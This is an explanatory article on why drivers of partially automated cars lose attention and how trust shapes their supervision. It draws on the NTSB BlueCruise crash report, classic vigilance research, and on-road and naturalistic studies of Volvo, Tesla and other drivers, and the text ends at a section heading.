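# Driver inattention and customer trust in automated driving

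## What a partially automated car asks of its driver

Many new cars can steer along a motorway and hold their speed, but still need a driver to watch the road and step in when the car makes a mistake. Engineers call this partial automation. The person's job changes from driving to supervising, which many people do poorly. Psychologists, crash investigators and regulators study why drivers of these cars become inattentive, how people come to trust the cars, and what carmakers could do to keep drivers involved.

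Ford's BlueCruise system allows hands-free driving on certain stretches of divided highway, which Ford has approved in advance and calls Blue Zones. The lane markings must be clear, and the driver must watch the road. On a trip to another city, the driver steers through town and up the slip road, then switches the system on in a Blue Zone. When a symbol on the dashboard changes, the driver can let go of the wheel. The car then keeps to the middle of its lane, including through bends, holds the speed the driver has set and slows behind slower traffic. It changes lanes when the driver taps the turn signal, and some versions do so without the tap. It also shifts slightly away from vehicles that come close in the next lane. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze, and the system gives an alert if the driver looks away from the road for too long. Hands-free driving ends where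 the Blue Zone ends or the lane markings give out.

For long stretches the driver's hands and feet may have nothing to do. The driver still has to:

- watch the road the whole time, including for things the car cannot detect
- brake or steer away from a hazard without waiting for a warning
- notice when the automation itself fails, and take over at once
- judge whether the road, the traffic and the weather suit the system in the first place
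- keep to a lawful speed, since the car may accept a setting above the limit

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, shows how much can depend on the driver watching the road. It examines two 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es that hit stationary cars at night with BlueCruise on. Above 65 mph, the cruise control in these cars did not slow for a stationary vehicle unless the sensors had earlier detected it moving. Ford chose this limit because the sensors can mistake a distant sign or bridge support for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, had no such cut-off, but Ford told the investigators that it did not expect systems of this generation to react to a stationary car at high speed in the dark. The owner's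 manual did not spell out either limit, so a driver approaching a broken-down car at 70 mph at night might well not have known that they were the only dependable safeguard.

### The SAE levels

Carmakers, regulators and journalists describe how person and car share the driving with a scale from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers. The scale divides driving into steering and speed control, detecting and responding to what happens on the road, and the fallback. The fallback is whatever has to happen when the system fails or reaches the limits of its operating conditions, which are the roads, speeds, weather and traffic the maker designed it for.

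| Level | Steering and speed | Detecting and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Car does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial automation | Car | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional automation | Car | Car | Person, on request | Limited |
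| 4: High automation | Car | Car | Car | Limited |
| 5: Full automation | Car | Car | Car | Wherever a typical human could drive |

An automation level describes the function in use, not the car. The Ford driver drove at Level 0 in town, with no automation running, and at Level 2 on the motorway.

The driver of a Level 2 car has to watch the road constantly. The car controls both steering and speed, but it cannot recognise or respond to some events on the road, and the driver has to handle all of these without knowing in advance which they will be. The driver also decides when to switch the system on. SAE International expects Level 3 and Level 4 systems, but not Level 2 systems, to monitor their operating conditions and prevent their own use outside them. Some Level 2 systems do restrict where they work, as BlueCruise does with its Blue Zones, but the driver generally has to know the system's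 limits.

Level 3 replaces the duty to watch with a duty to be available. SAE International gives the example of a feature that does all the driving in slow, stop-and-go motorway traffic. The person may look away but must take over when the car issues a request, which should come early enough for a proper response. The person must not sleep or ignore an obvious mechanical failure, such as a broken suspension part, even when it triggers no request. Whether people can resume driving quickly enough after looking away is a separate research question.

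At Level 4 the person is a passenger. If the system fails or reaches the limits of its operating conditions and nobody responds, the car brings itself to a safe state, for instance by stopping, so a passenger may sleep on the motorway. Waymo's driverless taxis, which carry riders within mapped areas, are at this level.

The manufacturer assigns a car's level according to what it intends the person to do, so no test can measure the level. People often misread it as a grade for how well the car drives. A car built for a supervising driver remains at Level 2 even if it drives faultlessly for a year, and a person who spends that year looking at a phone is still its driver. Likewise, a prototype designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test operator sits in it, ready to intervene, and does much the same job as the owner of a Level 2 car.

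SAE International also rules out fractional or qualified levels because they blur who does what, but the industry uses them anyway. "Level 2++" has become a common label for cars that handle city streets under supervision. A reader could easily take it to mean "nearly Level 3", though the driver has the same duty as at Level 2. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) examines how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use the scale. It finds that users consider the scale when buying a car, but that there are gaps between the clarity it offers and what its audiences understand, and between the topics it covers and what those audiences need. It also concludes that a clearly better scheme would be hard to write.

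### Hands-on and hands-free systems

Level 2 systems differ in whether the driver must keep hold of the wheel. The Mach-Es that the NTSB examined had a hands-on mode and a hands-free mode, and the driver had the same duty to watch the road in both. In hands-on mode, the car measured the force of the driver's hands on the wheel and the direction of their gaze, and gave a first visual warning after 15 seconds without steering input. This mode worked on any type of road with suitable lanes, at set speeds up to 113 mph. In hands-free mode, the driver needed a hand on the wheel only at the start, and after that the car monitored only their gaze. This mode worked only in Blue Zones, at speeds up to 80 mph.

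Ford's system has advanced well beyond the version in those cars. *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* (Dnistran, December 2026) reports that the current version, 1.4, stays engaged eight times longer than the first. This is more comfortable, but it also gives the driver fewer reminders that the system has limits. Ford's *Designed for Trust* reports that 1.2 million cars in 17 countries have BlueCruise, and that it covers 97% of controlled-access highways in the United States and Canada.

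General Motors has sold Super Cruise, also hands-free, since 2017. St. John and Householder (2026) reported in *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* that the company plans a version for 2028 that will let drivers look away from the road, which would require at least SAE Level 3. Volvo designed Pilot Assist to steer and hold speed while the driver keeps hold of the wheel.

Earlier versions of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) needed regular input at the steering wheel. Tesla now relies on a camera inside the car to check that the driver is watching the road, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (August 2026). The system works on city streets as well as motorways, but it is still Level 2, so the driver has to supervise it. In October 2026, Tesla renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe and kept the old name in the United States (Lambert,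 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Later that month, the company promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars for 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*).

Other manufacturers are following Tesla in extending supervised automation beyond motorways. Levin's *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* lists Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Rivian among the companies that plan to launch such systems in 2027. Their drivers will have to supervise the car among traffic lights, pedestrians and four-way stops, where there is far more to miss than on a motorway.

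The Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 academic studies for the British government, describes newer systems that start manoeuvres by themselves, and notes that the driver's responsibility and liability stay the same however much the car does. Britain has passed an Automated Vehicles Act for cars that need no supervision, but as of March 2026 the relevant parts were not yet in force. Germany's transport ministry likewise says that drivers using Tesla's system must pay attention at all times and remain fully responsible. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a Tesla advertisement with a 93-year-old at the wheel, although the company's fine print requires the driver to watch the road. Osmonbekov points out that the drivers with most to gain from the help may be the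 least able to supervise it.

### Trust, reliance and their failures

Trust is a person's expectation that the car will handle a situation in which that person could be harmed. Reliance is leaving some part of the driving to the car, and it may follow from trust. But an exhausted driver may rely on a system without trusting it much, and a driver who trusts it a great deal may keep watching the road out of habit.

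Overreliance means leaving tasks to the system that it cannot reliably do. Misuse means using a system where nobody should rely on it, such as using steering assistance on a road the maker did not design it for. Disuse means rejecting a system that would have helped, as when a driver annoyed by false alarms turns off the emergency braking. Complacency means checking the system too rarely because it has worked so far.

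Researchers hope drivers will have calibrated trust, trust that matches what the system can do in the current situation. A driver with calibrated trust might let BlueCruise hold the lane on a clear afternoon but take over well before reaching a line of stopped traffic.

Trust also means something different for each of the people around an automated car. Too much trust undermines a driver's supervision of the car. A passenger in a driverless taxi has nothing to supervise, and trust determines whether they get in and whether they stay calm during an odd manoeuvre. Other road users, such as a pedestrian at a crossing or the driver of the car in front, never chose the system and often cannot tell whether it is on. They still have to guess what the car will do next, and they bear much of the risk. In the two BlueCruise crashes, the Ford drivers had minor injuries, while the three people who died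 were the drivers of other cars.

### From trust to a missed hazard

What supervising drivers hear about a car and experience in it shapes how much they trust it. Their trust affects how closely they watch the road, and so whether they catch a system failure in time. The studies that the Department for Transport reviewed give some support to each of the earlier steps. Drivers often overestimated what Level 2 systems could handle, trust generally grew with familiarity, and drivers who trusted too much paid less attention, responded less well and turned more often to secondary tasks such as using a phone. These findings are mostly associations, however, and the reviewers asked for long-term studies of how behaviour changes in everyday driving. They also warned against applying the findings to the newest systems, which do more of the driving than those studied.

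The crash in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024 follows the chain closely. At 9:45 p.m., a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at about 75 mph in the centre lane of an interstate highway when it approached a Honda stopped in the same lane. A car ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the Honda. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked, and the driver's attention was probably on the navigation screen. The NTSB attributed the distraction to overreliance on the automation. It inferred this from the driver's behaviour, since no instrument in the car records trust. The inference is uncertain because a driver can also stare at a navigation screen in a car without automation.

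The role of trust is harder to isolate in the Philadelphia crash a week later. The NTSB again found overreliance, and also misuse, but this driver had been drinking, was probably using a phone, and was driving at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit.

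## Why attention fades when the car drives well

A partially automated car that made a mistake every few minutes would keep its driver busy, but the cars on sale go far longer between mistakes. Psychologists had reason to expect drivers' attention to fade in these conditions long before such cars went on sale. People who only watch a machine may gradually notice less, lose track of what is going on, or start thinking about something else. They may also decide that the machine can manage without them and turn to another task. Most of the early evidence comes from radar displays, control rooms and cockpits, so researchers have since had to test how well it applies to drivers.

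### Watching for rare events

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study how well people keep watch on a display. In the test he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a clock-like dial in single steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. People did better with shorter sessions, breaks and feedback. Later researchers found the same decline in many jobs where a person oversees an automated system, including train operation and the detection of computer intrusions.

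Little of what a supervising driver sees on a motorway calls for action, even though there is more to look at than on a dial. An event that does call for action may come only once in weeks of driving.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, applied the vigilance findings to people who oversee automated industrial plants. She argued that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. This overstates the effect, since Mackworth's figures show that performance declines but does not collapse. She also argued that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, a claim that does not depend on the half-hour limit.

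The ironies in Bainbridge's title come from how engineers divide the work. They automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including overseeing a system they installed because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge called the resulting job "very boring but very responsible". Operators who only watch also lose the skill the job requires, because they get no practice at controlling the plant. When they have to step in, something unusual has probably gone wrong, and they need more skill than usual. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need help, may need the greatest investment in training.

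Some industrial plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings at intervals. Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a driver can rest a hand on the wheel without paying attention to the road.

### Out of the loop

A person who steers and brakes has to keep track of the surrounding traffic, because each correction depends on where the other cars are and what they are about to do. Psychologists call this situation awareness, which means seeing what is there, understanding it and predicting what comes next. A driver who is only supervising can let this awareness lapse without immediate consequence.

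Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested what happens when people suddenly have to take over from automation. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and then made the system fail. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. The researchers thought awareness most likely fell because people had gone from actively working on the task to passively taking in information. People who kept more control over the task lost less awareness.

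A driver can be looking at the road and still respond late. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a driver whose car fails to slow for a stopped vehicle has a few seconds to understand the situation and respond.

Mind-wandering has a similar effect. The driver's eyes may stay on the road while their thoughts are on work or dinner, so researchers usually can detect it only by asking the driver. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) spent six to eight weeks following 30 people who were new to partial automation. The drivers reported becoming more comfortable with letting their minds wander as they got used to the car. But Strayer and colleagues also cite a 2022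 on-road experiment in which Weaver's group questioned drivers at intervals and found that automation did not significantly affect how often their minds wandered.

### Drift and choice

A vigilance decrement is involuntary, and people often notice only afterwards that their mind has wandered, whereas picking up a phone is a decision. That decision may even seem sensible, since a driver who has checked the car's steering many times and never found a fault has some reason to check less.

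Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied how people divide their attention when a machine seems to be working well. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's detection rate was constant for some people, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

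After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. The constant group included people whose automation was consistently poor, so predictability seems to have mattered as well as quality. In a further test, when participants had nothing to do except monitor the system, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied.

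A later review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), likewise found complacency when manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. A supervising driver has few manual tasks left, but a phone or navigation screen can add one. On this account, a driver who takes on a secondary task is more likely to miss the car's mistakes, even if they are just as alert. A driver with no secondary task may still miss mistakes because their attention drifts, especially on a long trip. The good results for people who only monitored may not apply to long trips, because the sessions were short and failures were frequent enough for reliability to change every ten minutes.

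Carmakers could not sensibly apply the finding by deliberately varying a car's performance. Bainbridge had already warned against making a system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

### How a better car can produce more uncaught failures

Suppose that situations needing the driver arise at a rate of *f* per mile, and that the driver catches each one with probability *c*. The rate of uncaught failures per mile is then

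$$f(1 - c)$$

Improving the car lowers *f*. If the driver watches less closely as a result, *c* falls too, and the product can rise or fall. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Car and driver | *f* | *c* | Uncaught failures per 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early system, attentive driver | 1 in 1,000 miles | 0.99 | 1 |
| Better system, equally attentive driver | 1 in 10,000 miles | 0.99 | 0.1 |
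| Better system, break-even | 1 in 10,000 miles | 0.90 | 1 |
| Better system, less attentive driver | 1 in 10,000 miles | 0.85 | 1.5 |

In the last row, the car needs help a tenth as often, but uncaught failures are 50% more frequent than with the early system. To find the break-even value, set the better system's rate equal to the early one's:

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}(1 - c) = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

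This gives 1 − *c* = 0.1, so *c* = 0.90. More generally, if the car's failure rate falls by some factor, the driver's chance of missing a failure can rise by the same factor before the benefit is gone. Here the car fails one-tenth as often, so the driver could go from missing 1% of failures to missing 10%.

A fall in *c* from 0.99 to 0.85 is plausible because the driver gets very little practice at stepping in. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to step in about once a month with the early system and about once every ten months with the better one.

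This effect has a limit. If the system needed help less than once in 100,000 miles, uncaught failures would be rarer than with the early system even if the driver never looked up. The danger lies in systems between these two, which drive well enough that drivers stop paying attention but still need drivers to step in.

The formula treats all failures as equally dangerous, although a car that drifts slowly towards a lane marking gives its driver more time than one that fails to brake. It also ignores the fact that many uncaught failures end without a crash because another driver reacts or there is nothing to hit. It compares two automated cars and does not show whether either is safer than driving by hand. The crucial number, *c*, is hard to measure because a driver who brakes in good time leaves little evidence that the car needed help.

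### Measurements on real roads

Instruments attached to drivers might show whether supervising the car makes them drowsy or disengaged. Researchers at the University of Utah have looked for signs of this for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, on two interstate highways near Salt Lake City.

The researchers relied heavily on a simple reaction task. A small device on the driver's arm vibrates every three to five seconds, and the driver presses a finger button against the steering wheel. Responses should be slower when driving takes more attention. They also recorded the brain's electrical activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG). Alpha activity at the back of the head rises sharply when people close their eyes, so high values suggest that a driver is taking in less of the scene. Theta activity at the front rises with mental effort.

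The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* (2020) reports results from 71 drivers, most of them new to such systems. With automation on, they responded more slowly, missed more vibrations and had lower alpha activity. The researchers concluded that the drivers were paying more attention to the road than when driving by hand. The drivers also reported more excitement and nervousness. More than 80% said they would not feel comfortable using the system without monitoring it closely.

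Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021) apparently analysed the same experiment in *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated Driving*, since the number of drivers, their ages and the cars all match. They found no significant difference in heart rate, heart-rate variability or reaction time. A Bayesian analysis, which weighs the evidence for and against a difference, strongly favoured no difference. This paper and the earlier analysis differ on whether automation raised the drivers' attention, but neither found the expected loss of arousal.

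However, the conditions favoured alertness. Each drive lasted about 20 minutes, with a short break before the next. That is about how long complacency took to appear in the 1993 flight simulation, and less than Mackworth's half-hour. A researcher sat in the passenger seat, and the drivers had been trained and could not use their phones.

Strayer and colleagues dealt with the lack of experience. They tested 30 new users, lent them the cars for commuting for six to eight weeks, and then repeated the test. McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) also reported the before-and-after comparison, in *This Is Your Brain on Autopilot 2.0*. The average reaction times, in milliseconds, were:

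| Road | Session | Manual | Automated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, busy interstate | Before | 431 | 476 | 45 |
| Straight, busy interstate | After | 419 | 439 | 20 |
| Winding mountain interstate | Before | 435 | 483 | 48 |
| Winding mountain interstate | After | 434 | 479 | 45 |

The difference between automated and manual driving fell by more than half on the straight road but hardly changed on the winding one. Strayer and colleagues took this to mean that experienced users paid less attention to supervising the car where the driving was easy. But the drivers may have become better at supervising, so that doing it equally well took less effort. The reaction task cannot distinguish between these explanations. Even after weeks of practice, responses were slower with automation than without it, which does not suggest that the drivers had stopped paying attention.

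The EEG showed no significant effect of automation, before or after the practice period, but it could easily have missed a modest loss of attention. Alpha activity was about four times higher when people rested with their eyes closed than when they drove, as expected, but it did not differ significantly between driving and doing the reaction task in a parked car. It did, however, differ slightly between the two roads.

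Another on-road study, *Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles* (2024), found that alpha activity was highly repeatable across tests, more so than the reaction task. But a repeatable measure can still respond poorly to small changes.

Strayer and colleagues also filmed the drivers during their commutes, without a researcher in the car. They compared automated driving with manual driving, including days when they had told the drivers to leave the automation off. The drivers did not fidget more or show more signs of fatigue with automation than without it. Commutes are fairly short and familiar, so these results do not rule out drowsiness on a four-hour night drive.

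### Tiring and under-stimulating at once

The Utah researchers took slower reactions to mean that the driver was working harder. Lohani and colleagues point out that drowsiness and fatigue also slow reactions on the same task, so a slow response might come from a driver who is concentrating intensely or from one who is half asleep. They measured heart rate partly to tell the two apart, since it should rise with stress and fall with boredom.

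The same driver can plausibly find supervision demanding at some times and merely monotonous at others. Steering gives a driver a steady supply of small tasks that help hold attention. Without them, the driver has to make an effort to keep attention on the road. The scene does little to raise arousal (how awake and activated the body is), but the driver cannot relax, and the effort becomes tiring. If the driver gives up the effort, workload (how much mental capacity the task takes up) falls and only the monotony remains. An average over a whole drive, or over many drivers, could mix these states and show no change.

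This may help to explain why the literature is inconsistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes studies that found lower workload, higher workload and no difference. An earlier team that included Biondi took poorer performance on a detection task as a sign of lower workload, the opposite of the Utah interpretation. A team led by Kim found higher workload and attributed it to the demands of supervising the system for a long time.

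Simulator studies have more often shown a loss of attention. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (2017) reports such a loss even in brief drives, based on brain responses. Participants drove on a simulated two-lane rural road with no other vehicles in their lane and only light oncoming traffic. Strayer and colleagues suggest that the danger on real roads may keep drivers engaged in a way that simulators do not capture.

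In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze of 34 people in a simulator that switched between manual and Level 3 driving. Unlike most such experiments, this one gave people no secondary task. During automated driving, people looked more at a tablet showing information about the drive and much less at the speedometer. The share of time people spent looking through the windscreen did not differ significantly between the two modes (p = 0.506), which does not support the paper's conclusion that manual driving drew more attention to the scene outside. The windscreen measure counted scenery as well as road, and Level 3 drivers can expect an alert when they need to take over, so the result applies only loosely to someone supervising a Level 2 car.

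Attention may have drifted during the session. As it went on, people took longer to first look at the outside scene during automated stretches, but less time during manual driving. The change was small compared with what Cai and colleagues report from an earlier experiment by Pipkorn's group, in which people did have other things to do. Drivers in that experiment directed 41% of their gaze at the road during automated driving, against 75% during manual driving. The two experiments differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that an available secondary task draws more attention from the road than automation does by itself.

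Vasta and Biondi's pooled results are consistent with this. Across 41 studies with 1,482 participants, about half of them done on real roads, they found no significant difference in workload between manual and partially automated driving. But people were more likely to look away from the road and to take up a secondary task when the automation was on.

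## How drivers and test operators behave in real use

People tend to drive well when a researcher is sitting beside them, so researchers use naturalistic studies to observe ordinary commutes, putting cameras in cars and leaving the drivers alone for weeks or months. In most of these studies, drivers do more secondary tasks with partial automation on than with it off. The size of the increase varies between studies, and some of the difference may come from when drivers choose to switch the system on.

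### Four weeks with a borrowed Volvo

From late 2016 to 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent two Volvo S90s to commuters around Boston for four weeks at a time. The cars had Pilot Assist, Volvo's hands-on system, and adaptive cruise control that could be used alone while the driver steered. After about 90 minutes of training, the drivers used the cars as they would their own. Analysts then reviewed the video and noted when drivers handled a phone, pressed the car's controls, ate, groomed themselves, reached for something or had both hands off the wheel.

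In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) reported on the first ten drivers. As these drivers got used to Pilot Assist, they became more likely to let go of the wheel or handle a phone than when they drove manually. Many people know the result from an IIHS news release, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), where IIHS originally put hands-off driving at more than 12 times as likely as in manual driving. IIHS then found errors in the video coding, recoded the footage and raised the figure to 17, but described it as a change since the start of the study. In the team's later tables, 17 is the comparison with manual driving, and the change since the first two weeks is just under ten.

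These large ratios come from very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers used Pilot Assist for about an hour in total. They had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that time, or roughly four minutes, compared with 0.6% of their manual driving.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers and 138.8 hours on motorways and similar roads. The table shows the share of time each group spent on secondary tasks involving the hands and eyes.

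| Group | Weeks | Hours with Pilot Assist | Driving manually | With Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 1.6 | 12.1% | 5.7% |
| A | 3–4 | 1.0 | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 2.4 | 12.8% | 7.4% |
| B | 3–4 | 0.6 | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 1–2 | 18.0 | 15.2% | 31.8% |
| C | 3–4 | 7.9 | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Drivers in Groups A and B at first did fewer other things with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually, but by the end they did more. They may have been wary of a new system and then relaxed. Some of the wary drivers may also have stopped using it, leaving mostly people who trusted it in the later hours. Reagan and colleagues think this probably exaggerated the change. Group B's 24.7% is about nine minutes, nearly all of it spent on eating, grooming and similar activities, so one or two long meals could account for much of it.

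Group C supplied far more data, and from the start its drivers were doing something else for about a third of the time they used Pilot Assist. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) explains that the team had begun recruiting people who drove a lot on highways. Group C's training stressed the system's benefits, while the earlier training had stressed its limits. Volvo had also updated the software twice, so the steering cut out less often and the reminders to hold the wheel were more prominent. The researchers could not separate the effects of these differences. The journal version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that spending many hours on roads where the system performs well may have brought the change on sooner.

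The analysts counted group C's drivers as doing tasks for a third of the time, but the drivers were not necessarily looking away from the road for that long. Holding a phone counted as a task even if the driver was looking ahead. Across all of group C's driving, people held a phone for 9% of the time and manipulated one for only 0.5%. Pressing buttons on the steering wheel also counted, and drivers use such buttons to operate the automation.

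In the statistical model, which allows for repeated observations of the same person, Group C's odds of doing a secondary task were 2.25 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving during the first two weeks (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 4.58). In the last two weeks the ratio was 1.34 (0.69 to 2.59), which is compatible with no difference. The raw gap hardly changed between the two periods, so a few heavy users may account for much of it.

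Cruise control alone generally had a smaller effect than Pilot Assist. This suggests that people take up other tasks mainly once the car is steering, although few drivers in groups A and B used cruise control for long.

### Where Tesla drivers look

An MIT team led by Alberto Morando used recordings of Tesla owners' everyday driving to compare drivers' glances before and after they switched off Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and speed control, on 290 occasions. According to ScienceAlert, most glances away from the road with Autopilot on went to the large screen in the middle of the dashboard. Of these, 22% lasted more than two seconds (more than 60 metres of travel at 70 mph), compared with 4% in manual driving.

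The drivers did not make up for these glances with longer looks at the road ahead, and they checked their mirrors and side windows less. Ulitskaya (2021), in *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds*, reports that two studies of other cars with similar functions, from 2013 and 2018, found that 8% to 11% of glances were long. Because those studies also involved different drivers and were done earlier, they are weak evidence that Tesla's system is worse than its rivals.

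The before-and-after comparison probably overstates Autopilot's effect somewhat. Drivers often switch it off because they are about to leave the motorway or deal with a difficult merge, when they would look at the road more in any car.

A companion study, *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021), avoids part of this problem by also covering the moment when the driver switches the system on. It followed 16 Tesla owners on highways with freely flowing traffic. Immediately after switching Autopilot on, the drivers looked down and at the centre screen more, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. Their behaviour then changed little until they were about to switch the system off.

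A drop in attention within moments of switching on the automation looks more like a decision than a vigilance decrement, which would build up gradually over the drive. The driver may trust the car to manage, or may have switched on the automation to do something else.

### Comparing "on" with "available but off"

Researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute compare driving with the system on to driving when it was available but off, which can remove many other differences. Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, studied 50 people who drove their own cars for a year. They paired each clip of automated driving with a clip of the same person driving with the system available but off, on the same day of the week and at a similar time and speed. They took only one clip from any trip so that one long trip could not dominate the results.

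The pairing compares each driver with themselves, so the result cannot be explained by people who use automation a lot also using their phones a lot. It also accounts for differences between times such as morning commutes and Saturday evenings, but it cannot ensure that the traffic, the weather or the driver's plans were the same.

The choice of comparison can even change the direction of a result. Dunn and colleagues also studied 120 people who borrowed a car for four weeks, without pairing the clips. Among the owners, errors of judgement, mostly speeding, appeared in 17.5% of clips with steering and speed automation available but off, and in 11% with both on. Among the borrowers, speeding was significantly more common with both on. The owners' greater experience might explain the difference, but so might the method, because pairing the owners' clips by speed would hide much of any tendency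 to drive faster with the system on.

In *Exploring Driver Adaptation to L2 System Features*, Klauer and Fincannon studied how behaviour changes with experience, apparently using drivers from the same two studies. They divided 82 borrowers' driving into the first three hours of Level 2 use, the next five, and all later use. Secondary tasks that research on older cars had classed as high-risk became more common from one stage to the next, but only with the system on. Among 33 owners, such tasks were more common with the system on than off. Klauer and Fincannon note that nobody yet knows whether these tasks are equally dangerous when the car is steering.

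The researchers also found that drivers chose higher speeds when they switched the system on than in comparable moments with it off. The gap widened after the first few hours of use. Drivers in their seventies showed a similar pattern. The figures record the speed drivers were willing to accept when they switched the system on, but the car may then have gone more slowly because of traffic.

*Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these analyses. It combines four naturalistic datasets: one of drivers new to Level 2 systems, two of experienced users, and one of drivers whose cars had no automation. Drivers did secondary tasks significantly more often, and for a significantly larger share of the time, when Level 2 was on than when it was available but off. New users took longer than experienced users to do tasks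 on the centre console and instrument panel, perhaps because they were still learning where everything was.

None of this shows how much extra distraction the automation causes. Suppose a driver would spend six minutes of an hour's commute on the phone in any car. If the driver now uses automation for half the trip and uses the phone only during that half, a researcher would find phone use for 20% of the automated time and none of the manual time, even though total phone use hasn't changed.

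Shifting phone use into the automated part of a drive would still affect safety. It might reduce the danger if the automation copes well with ordinary traffic, but increase it if the car meets something it cannot handle during those minutes. Reagan and colleagues argue that a secondary task should be safer with the car's support, other things being equal. They add that nobody has demonstrated this and that drivers may respond by doing more such tasks.

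The Volvo trial provides weak evidence that drivers shift secondary tasks between assisted and manual driving. Group C used Pilot Assist less than half as much in the last two weeks as in the first two, and its drivers did significantly more secondary tasks while driving manually. Some tasks may have moved back into manual driving, but the group had only nine drivers and their journeys changed, so the pattern could have other causes.

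A better test would compare people's total distraction across whole trips, with researchers choosing at random the days on which the system was available. Researchers could also look at the minutes before drivers switch it on. A project under way at the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety and Virginia Tech may do something like this, using recordings of more than 230 drivers, each for up to 18 months. According to the foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025), the researchers will examine whether people deliberately switch the system on when they plan a distracting task or feel drowsy. The cars are newer than those in most earlier studies, and many of those older cars lacked cameras to check the driver's attention. The foundation had posted no results by July 2026.

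### Drivers who appear to be asleep

In 2026 NBC News collected 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. Shepardson (2026), in *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*, reports that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited the collection in a September letter to the US transportation secretary and asked whether the road safety regulator had evaluated Tesla's safeguards against such misuse.

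A video can mislead viewers about whether someone is asleep. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, describes the people in the collection more loosely, as asleep or otherwise distracted. InsideEVs covered a Tesla driver who posted a video of herself and, when viewers thought she was asleep, replied that her eyes were open. Other drivers may pretend to be asleep for an audience.

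There is firmer evidence that some drivers sleep. One owner told NBC News that he sleeps while the system is running. "As it's gotten better, the taboo has ..." he said. Popa also reports that NBC found 13 citations issued to drivers in California.

The collection can't be used to estimate how common sleeping drivers are, because nobody knows how many hours of driving it was drawn from, and people post and share what is startling. The true number must be higher than the number on film, since nobody would be recording most of them. The 17 videos from 2026 do not establish a rising rate either, because more people were using these systems and reporters were looking for such videos.

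### Williston and Mountain View

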